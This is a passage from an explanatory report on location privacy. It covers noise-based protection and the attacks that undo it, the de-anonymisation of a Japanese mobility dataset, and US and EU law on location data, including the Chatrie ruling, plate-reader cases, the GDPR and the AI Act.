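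Bordenabe and colleagues proved that their method also gives the largest possible adversary error for its utility loss, as long as the same distance measures both. If an adversary could get closer to the truth by correcting the reports, the phone could have made the same correction before sending them. That would have reduced the loss without breaking the guarantee, which is impossible because the method already has the smallest loss the guarantee allows.

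The calculation grows quickly with the number of places, and the guarantee already requires about 120,000 separate limits for 50 places. Bordenabe and colleagues reduced the number of limits by imposing them only between places linked in a sparse network, which slightly increased the utility loss. In tests on location traces from 86 people in Beijing, their method lost clearly less utility than planar Laplace noise with the same ε.

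### When the prior is wrong

Suppose Ruth's phone blurs her location on the assumption that she makes 90% of her requests at the library, but she has begun a course of treatment and now makes 90% of them at the clinic. The phone keeps reporting the library, so her average utility loss is 180 metres instead of 20. An adversary who knows her new routine guesses the clinic and is wrong by 20 metres on average. Her utility loss is nine times as large, but she has no more privacy than before.

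The geo-indistinguishability guarantee still holds in this case because the reports add nothing to the adversary's knowledge. Shokri and colleagues' method has no such guarantee. To compare the two methods, Bordenabe and colleagues designed the noise for each person's whole day and tested it against adversaries who knew the person's habits in the morning, afternoon or night. At the same utility loss, these adversaries generally made larger errors against the geo-indistinguishable method.

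Oya and colleagues tested what happens when a phone learns its prior from other people. Using San Francisco check-ins from two social networks, they designed noise that should, in theory, make the adversary's average error equal the user's average loss. In practice, the error was smaller on both networks, and some users had very little privacy. Even training on 75,600 check-ins helped only slightly, because they reflected other people's habits.

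Results for taxi drivers were much closer to the theoretical one, even when the training data came from other drivers. One-way streets and compulsory turns restrict every driver in the same way, so one driver's past journeys predict another's well. For people who use an app only occasionally, the researchers propose starting with a general prior and revising it after each report. This beat a fixed prior in all their tests on unconnected check-ins, but did poorly for taxis because it ignored the order in which drivers visited places.

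### Finding the building behind a blurred point

An adversary with a map can sometimes work out the exact building from a blurred position. *Can Knowledge of Demographics and Privacy Parameters Break Location Privacy?*, by Schneider, Nanayakkara and colleagues at Leipzig and the Australian National University, tested nine adversaries against planar Laplace noise. Each user sent one blurred position, the time, and personal details in broad bands, such as an age range.

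One adversary knew nothing and guessed at random. Two knew what type of noise the phone had added, and one of these also knew ε. Three had a map of places. Of these, one had only the map, one also knew people's typical routines, and one instead knew the routines of people similar to the user. The other three had the same information as those three, but also knew both the type of noise and ε. The best-informed adversary drew a circle around the reported point, scored each place inside it by its distance and by how often similar people did the activity the place is used for, and picked the place with the highest score.

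The researchers used 55,650 simulated visits in New York, based on real people's time-use diaries, and the real home addresses of about 330,000 voters in North Carolina. In preliminary tests on part of this data, the best-informed adversary identified the right place this often:

| ε per metre | Average displacement | New York visits | North Carolina homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 km | 0.3% | 0.03% |
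| 0.005 | 400 metres | 2% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 200 metres | 5% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 40 metres | 27% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 20 metres | 42% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 4 metres | 77% | 97% |

In the main tests, adversaries guessed almost half the places correctly when ε was 0.1. The paper describes this setting as blurring of about 50 metres, but that is the radius the adversary searched. The noise moved locations by only 20 metres on average. In the restaurant example the average is 289 metres, and the table suggests that adversaries in New York would guess 2% to 5% of places correctly at that level. The study is therefore strong evidence against light noise but weaker evidence against heavier noise. An adversary who wants only the type of place needs less precision. The classifier that Wiedemann and colleagues tested in New York still labelled half of all places correctly with a radius of 200 metres.

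Knowing ε helped adversaries search the right area, but without a map they could not pick out the building. Personal details did not improve the results overall, although they helped identify schools and universities that students attended on weekdays. Places in the countryside were easier to find because there were fewer to choose from.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that apps should not disclose ε. Keeping it secret gives weak protection, because an adversary who collects several reports from one place can estimate ε from how widely they scatter. Another reason the New York results may be too high is that the simulated visits and the adversary's knowledge of people's routines came from the same diaries, so the adversary's assumptions fitted the data unusually well.

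### Undoing the protection on 100,000 traces

Whole traces are much harder to protect than single positions. YJMob100K is a public dataset of 100,000 people's movements in Japan over 75 days. Its publishers hid the city and the dates by replacing coordinates with squares on an unlabelled 200-by-200 grid and dates with the numbers 0 to 74. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* explains how researchers recovered both.

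To find the city, they compared the places where people gathered with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, trying eight ways of flipping and turning the grid. Nagoya matched almost perfectly. They then moved the grid over the map in small steps until the match stopped improving. The paper describes the result as precise to the metre, but each square is about 500 metres wide, so a sighting could be in any of the many buildings within a square.

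To find the dates, they used activity in ten residential squares to separate working days from days off. Five days off fell outside weekends, on four Mondays and a Tuesday. Only one sequence of Japanese public holidays between 2015 and 2024 fits this pattern, and it makes the first day 15 September 2019. Two other events support this date, as movement collapsed on the day Typhoon Hagibis struck and crowds at an exhibition centre peaked during the Nagoya Motor Show.

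The traces were just as distinctive before the reversal recovered the real places and dates, but an adversary could not compare a numbered square on day 27 with anything they knew. Afterwards, knowing the square and half-hour of two sightings was enough to single out about 97% of people. Home and work squares alone singled out 68%, and adding the next most visited square raised this to 91%. Among people who had been near sensitive places such as clinics or party offices, more than half could be singled out by the three such squares they visited most. The researchers did not try to name anyone.

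They then tested whether other protections would work better, measuring both privacy and usefulness. When they added geo-indistinguishable noise on a scale of 1 km, Nagoya was still the best match. Errors in locating people's homes grew only to a limited extent as they added more noise.

Next they tried randomised response, which reports the true square with a certain probability and otherwise picks another square at random. With 40,000 squares and an ε of 6, it reports the true square only about 1% of the time, but a person's home still stands out because they keep going back to it. If a phone sends 1,000 reports from home, about ten will give the right square, while the other 990 will scatter so widely that few squares appear more than once.

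The researchers found no good setting of ε for this method. When ε was 2 or less, people's homes and workplaces were much harder to find, but estimates of how many people were in each square were badly distorted. When ε was 6 or more, the estimates were accurate again, but so were the guesses about home and work. The researchers also shuffled the squares separately for each person, which made the data nearly useless for most analyses but still left Nagoya identifiable as the most likely city.

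Publishing a region instead of a point has a similar weakness. Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *Learning to Attack*, hid each position in a region of at least ten grid squares, so that a random guess had at most a 10% chance of being right. Their program learned how people usually move and used the regions before and after each position to narrow it down. On average, its error was 22% lower than when it attacked each region separately. For traces in Beijing, the error fell from 265 metres to 204. Without one of its learning steps, the program did worse than the separate attacks on three of the four datasets. A publisher could use larger regions, but that would make the data less useful.

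### Totals, synthetic traces and computing on the phone

Many users of location data don't need individual traces. A transport planner may only want to know how many people travel between two districts each morning, and a city can publish that total with some noise added. As with the hourly district counts, the noise matters much less in a large total than in a small one. Adding up 25 districts makes the total about 25 times as large but the noise only about five times as large, because independent errors partly cancel. Noisy totals work well for large areas and busy routes, but badly for a village bus route. Planners can also use them only for questions that the city chose in advance.

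Synthetic traces offer more flexibility, because researchers can analyse them in ways the publisher did not foresee. A program learns patterns from real traces, then generates movements for invented people. But Cui and colleagues cite evidence that such programs can memorise and reproduce their training data. If only one real person travels from a certain farm to a certain clinic, a synthetic trace that copies the journey discloses it. A program that avoids rare journeys would protect that person, but planners could no longer use its output to study rural access to healthcare.

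Adding a formal guarantee to the training reduces this risk but can require a lot of computing. The researchers who reversed the Japanese dataset did not test one such method because part of its calculation grows with the cube of the number of squares. Going from 400 squares to 40,000 would make that part a million times larger.

Computing on the device avoids the trade-off for some services. If a forecast for one town takes a kilobyte, Ruth's phone can download forecasts for 500 towns and pick hers without revealing where she is. It can also navigate with a stored map, using her exact position. This uses storage and battery power, and the stored information may be out of date. A taxi company still has to know where to collect her, and live traffic reports need some drivers to share their movements.

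### Public release or controlled access?

Some research, such as a study of how people change their whole day during an epidemic, does need real individual traces. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* concludes that current methods cannot protect rich traces without severely reducing their usefulness, and calls for new ones. A more pessimistic view is that no method can succeed, because the regular places and routes that make a trace useful also identify its owner.

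Supporters of controlled access accept that exact traces are identifiable and try to limit who uses them and for what purpose. Approved researchers work on a secure system that logs their searches, and they can take away only checked results. Purpose limits can forbid them to look for named people or to reuse the data for advertising. Schneider and colleagues followed some of these practices voluntarily. They kept their data on local devices and secured networks, published only overall results and did not try to identify anyone.

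Keeping exact traces in a secure system preserves the detail that blurring destroys, but it relies on the people with access not to misuse it. Plate-reader networks also restrict who can use them and for what purposes, yet officers have allegedly used them to follow former partners. A breach of the secure system would also expose the exact traces, whereas hacking a website that holds only noisy totals would reveal nothing new.

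Unlike public release, controlled access lets a dataset's managers tighten the rules when someone discovers a new attack. The researchers told the publishers of YJMob100K and Japan's privacy regulator what they had found, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The evidence so far favours keeping detailed traces out of public datasets. It is less clear how well controlled access works, because misuse by insiders can go unnoticed.

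Neither approach affects sightings from sensors outside the system. Ruth's phone may blur its position by 289 metres on average, but the supermarket camera still places her at the entrance at 2.40. That sighting also makes the blurring less effective around that time. If she walks at 80 metres a minute, she must have been within 160 metres of the entrance at 2.38, whatever her phone reported.

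## How does the law treat location records and what is inferred from them?

Anyone standing beside the ring road at 8.10 could have seen Ruth drive past. One view is that she can't object if police record the same thing with a camera, because she had already shown her movements to the public. The opposing view, which lawyers call the argument from aggregation, is that a compiled record reveals what no passer-by could see. If a particular stranger has a one in 100 chance of being present at any one of ten sightings of Ruth, and the chances are independent, the chance of being present at all ten is one in 10²⁰. A database search can return all ten in seconds. Critics of the argument ask how combining sightings can be unlawful when police may freely collect each one, and how many sightings it would take.

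In the United States, this dispute is mainly about the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. If something police do counts as a search, they usually need a warrant. A judge can issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and if the warrant specifies what police may search. When police break these rules, a court can suppress the evidence, which stops prosecutors from using it.

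In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that obtaining seven days of mobile-mast records was a search. The Court said people can reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", partly because following someone for so long used to be too expensive to do often.

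### Chatrie and the 150-metre circle

In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police had footage of him apparently talking on a phone but no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant for Google's records. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June, sets out what followed. The geofence was a circle with a radius of 150 metres, or about seven hectares, which also included a church. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position roughly every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google disclosed the records in three steps:

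| Step | What Google gave police | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions inside the circle during one hour, without names | 19 |
| 2 | Positions anywhere during two hours, without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names and contact details | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery. The second step included people's movements outside the circle, and three of the nine traces showed visits to places such as homes, a school and a hospital. This made the step less anonymous than it looks, because a trace that leads to someone's house can be enough to identify them without Google's help.

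Six of the nine justices agreed that police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, compared the records with those in *Carpenter*. Location History typically recorded 720 positions a day, against an average of 101 for Timothy Carpenter's phone. Like phone mast records, it let police look back at the movements of people who were not suspects at the time.

The government argued that two hours of location records were too few to reveal much. Kagan replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can be private, and that the Fourth Amendment applies even when police take only a few records. Police could also choose the most useful two hours from a complete record.

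The government's other argument relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Chatrie had switched Location History on. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly prompted users to do so, and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. She wrote that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves a similar choice, so they can't lose their protection by making it.

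Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but his reason was that the records were Chatrie's property. He asked why two hours of digital tracking should invade Chatrie's privacy if an officer could have followed him for just as long. That question is hard for anyone who relies on aggregation, because two hours of records is a small amount to aggregate. Kagan's answer depends more on the size of the database than on the amount police took from it.

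Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought *Carpenter* did not extend to a short record, centred on a public place, from a service many people do without. He pointed out that bank records can also reveal visits to a psychiatrist or donations to a church, yet police need no warrant for them. He asked whether police would now need one for someone's Amazon purchases. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of the dissent in which Alito said the Court should not have decided the case.

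The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unlawful, because officers chose whom to investigate further without asking a judge. The officers had first requested more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

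The ruling may not help Chatrie himself, because courts can admit evidence from a defective warrant if police relied on it in good faith. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that this exception will almost certainly apply to him. Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020, but it says it can no longer answer such warrants because it moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices in July 2025. Many other apps still store locations on company servers, and NC Criminal Law gives Starbucks as an example.

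In August 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi cited the decision when he ruled against "tower dumps", in which police obtain records of all the phones that used a mast (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*). *Chatrie* concerned data that police had demanded, so it did not settle whether they need a warrant to buy data from a broker.

### Three rulings on plate readers

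Both sides of the argument over plate readers can quote *Chatrie*. Kagan gave two reasons why *Knotts* did not apply to phone records: the beeper was a rudimentary device, and it followed a car only on public roads. A national network of plate readers is far from rudimentary, but public roads are mostly what it records. Three courts ruled on plate readers in autumn 2026:

| | Oklahoma, *United States v. Kyle* | Alabama | California, *SIREN v. San Jose* |
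|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 October | Late November | 2 October |
| Legal basis | Fourth Amendment | Fourth Amendment | State constitution |
| Result | Judge Sara Hill suppressed the evidence | Judge Bill Lewis refused to suppress it | The judge dismissed the lawsuit |
| Appeal | No decision announced by 7 October | None reported by 25 November | The plaintiffs' lawyers say they will appeal |

In the Oklahoma case, a sheriff's deputy searched Flock's database for a car because it had a California plate. He entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as the grounds for the search, although the libertarian magazine Reason reports that he had not yet seen a violation. The search returned more than 50 sightings of the car in several states over about a month. He stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle. He questioned her about her travels and found methamphetamine in the car.

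Hill acknowledged that plate readers are less precise and comprehensive than phone records, but she objected that they collect information on every passing vehicle and let police use it later for any purpose. As Smalley reports, she also noted that people carry phones in public, where others can see them, yet the Supreme Court had protected phone records.

Lewis found this unpersuasive in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. According to Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, Lewis described the database as a source of snapshots, not a 24-hour surveillance system, because it records a car only when it passes a camera. Hill had warned that the cameras could become like a fleet of drones over a city, but Lewis replied that a court must rule on what the system does now.

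The California lawsuit challenged warrantless searches of records from nearly 500 cameras in San Jose. In *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, Nishar and Crocker (2026) say the judge ignored the importance of the Supreme Court's decisions on aggregation and severely underestimated the harm from plate readers. They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the plaintiffs.

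Hill and Lewis described very different amounts of data from those in *Chatrie*. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, while a phone that records its position every two minutes would produce 21,600. But a low count doesn't guarantee privacy, because two sightings on either side of a clinic can reveal a visit. An Ohio opinion excerpted in *N.D.Ohio* lists earlier cases with widely varying amounts of data. One had two images, another had about two dozen sightings over ten weeks, and in a third a single Flock search returned 2,500 results. The judge refused to suppress the evidence but warned that police who continue to search without a warrant put such evidence at risk. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, the judge called the issue "a close and difficult constitutional question".

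Counting sightings also fits awkwardly with *Chatrie*, which rejected the idea that a search must go too far before the Fourth Amendment applies. A test based on the size of the database might require a warrant to look up even one sighting, while the result of a test based on how much police retrieve could depend on a company's storage policy. Hill's ruling relied partly on the 30 days of history available. Under the seven-day standard that Flock announced in August 2026, the same search would have returned about 12 sightings if they were evenly spread.

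For now, Hill's view is in the minority. MacLean and Zwillinger (2026), in *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment*, list contrary federal rulings in Virginia, Illinois, Ohio and Florida. The Virginia judge found that Norfolk's cameras did not "blanket" the city or reveal the whole of anyone's movements. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent cases nevertheless indicate that plate readers are unconstitutional. The trial judges' decisions do not bind other courts. Rulings in the appeals before the Fourth, Fifth and Seventh Circuits, which are regional federal appeals courts, will carry more weight. An appeal in Kyle's case might not resolve the issue, because Hill also found that the deputy had unlawfully prolonged the traffic stop, and a higher court could exclude the drugs for that reason alone.

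The outcome could affect searches made for reasons other than ordinary crime. Sanders reports that in May 2025, authorities in Texas searched 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that his office was trying to get her to a hospital.

### Stronger protection at home

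American courts have been much more willing to protect people from surveillance of their homes. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that pointing a thermal imager at a house was a search, even though it detected only heat. For the same reason, police would probably need a warrant to use Wi-Fi signals to detect someone breathing indoors. In 2018, the Seventh Circuit ruled that a city conducted a search by collecting homes' electricity readings every 15 minutes. The court allowed the programme because the city collected the data to run its electricity supply, not to investigate crimes, but said it might rule differently if police had easy access to the data.

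The supreme courts of Colorado and South Dakota have also ruled against police who aimed a camera at a home for months without a warrant, according to a lawyer quoted by Reason (2025). He said both courts stressed that long-term recording reveals when residents are usually at home. This is again the argument from aggregation, and it succeeded even though a neighbour could have seen each arrival from the street.

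### When a trace counts as personal data in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, binds both companies and public bodies. It applies to data about anyone who is identified or identifiable, and lists location data among the things that can identify a person. Under recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the data's holder or another person is "reasonably likely" to use to identify them, given factors such as cost, time and the technology available.

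The law can therefore cover more data as searches get cheaper. If AI agents can try to name the person behind a trace for a few dollars, as in the Swiss experiment, a company would struggle to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to do so. A detailed trace normally still falls under the GDPR after names are removed.

Under EU law, whether data counts as personal can depend on who holds it. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a changing internet address could be personal data for a website that had a legal way to get the user's name from the internet provider. In September 2025, it confirmed that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for the organisation that holds the key linking codes to names, but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. A recipient of a detailed location trace can often identify the person without that key.

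The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other things. An organisation generally can't process such data without explicit consent or another specific exception. Coordinates don't explicitly include any of this information, so the protection would be weak if it covered only explicit statements.

On 1 August 2022, the Court of Justice rejected that narrow reading in case C-184/20. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests. An ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, and one man objected. The Court held that publishing the name of someone's partner could indirectly reveal their sexual orientation, and that data that let a reader deduce such a fact get the extra protection. By the same reasoning, records of weekly visits to a mosque or a cancer clinic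 can be sensitive data.

Two later rulings deal with inferences that may be wrong. In 2023, in a case about Meta, the Court said the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024, it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even if the customer may have been buying for somebody else. A broker therefore can't easily defend a list of "patients" by saying that some of them only took someone else to the clinic.

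Read literally, these rulings might make almost any month-long location trace sensitive, because most people eventually visit a doctor, a place of worship or a political meeting. A delivery company would then need a special exception to know where its drivers had been. A narrower reading would apply the extra protection only when whoever holds the trace matches stops to places or makes such matching likely. The Court has not adopted that limit for location traces.

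### Live face recognition under the AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from identifying people live by their faces or other biometric features in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for particular missing people or victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

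Even then, the country must have passed a law that allows it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours. The Croydon cameras, which helped police arrest people for a wide range of offences, would be hard to fit within these limits, but the AI Act does not apply to British police.

The Act is more lenient about searches of recorded footage. Police looking for a suspect must generally get approval within 48 hours, and they may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The ban on live identification doesn't cover shops. They must instead satisfy the GDPR, which treats a face template used to identify someone as sensitive data.

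The Act also bans using AI to sort people by their biometric data in order to deduce their religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Using AI to guess Ruth's religion from her face is therefore illegal under the Act, but the GDPR governs guesses based on where she goes at lunchtime on Fridays.

### Bills and vetoes

American legislators have taken a narrower approach than the GDPR, with separate rules for particular sales and devices. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped federal agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House passed it in April 2024, but it did not become law in that Congress.

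Some states restrict the sale of location data. Maryland banned companies from selling sensitive data, including precise locations, from October 2025, and Oregon banned the sale of precise locations from January 2026. Both define "precise" as within 1,750 feet (about 533 metres), so a company couldn't avoid the bans by moving each position 200 or 300 metres. It could still sell positions blurred to a kilometre with exact times, and the times can suggest what kind of place someone visited. The FTC's settlements with brokers and its order against General Motors set further limits, but only for the companies named in them.

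State laws on plate readers mostly limit how long police may keep records. New Hampshire requires police to delete a record within three minutes unless it matches a watchlist, so they cannot look back at other drivers' movements. Virginia set a limit of 21 days in 2025. That same year, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have set a 60-day limit for most records. He argued that police may not realise they need a record until later, especially in old unsolved cases. Deletion does have that drawback, but the same argument would justify keeping records of everyone's movements indefinitely.

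### Which sources each rule covers

| Rule | Nearby people and devices | Faces | Cars | Homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment (government only) | Phone records, but not public posts | Unsettled | Disputed for plate readers | Strong protection |
| GDPR (companies and most public bodies) | Device records and public posts | Yes, as sensitive data | Plates and telematics | Meter data and cameras facing the street |
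| AI Act's live ban (police only) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Maryland and Oregon sale bans (companies) | Precise phone locations | Not aimed at them | Precise telematics | Maryland excludes utility meter data |
| State storage limits | No | No | Plate readers only | No |

European police investigating crimes follow a separate directive, which allows them to use biometric data only where strictly necessary. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity, but the Court of Justice has interpreted that exemption narrowly. It ruled in 2003 that the exemption does not cover someone who publishes details of other people on an open web page, and in 2014 that it does not cover a householder whose security camera films the street. If Ruth's friend sends the lunch photograph only to a small family group, the exemption probably applies. A former partner who follows her privately may also fall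 outside most of these rules, but can still break laws against stalking and harassment.
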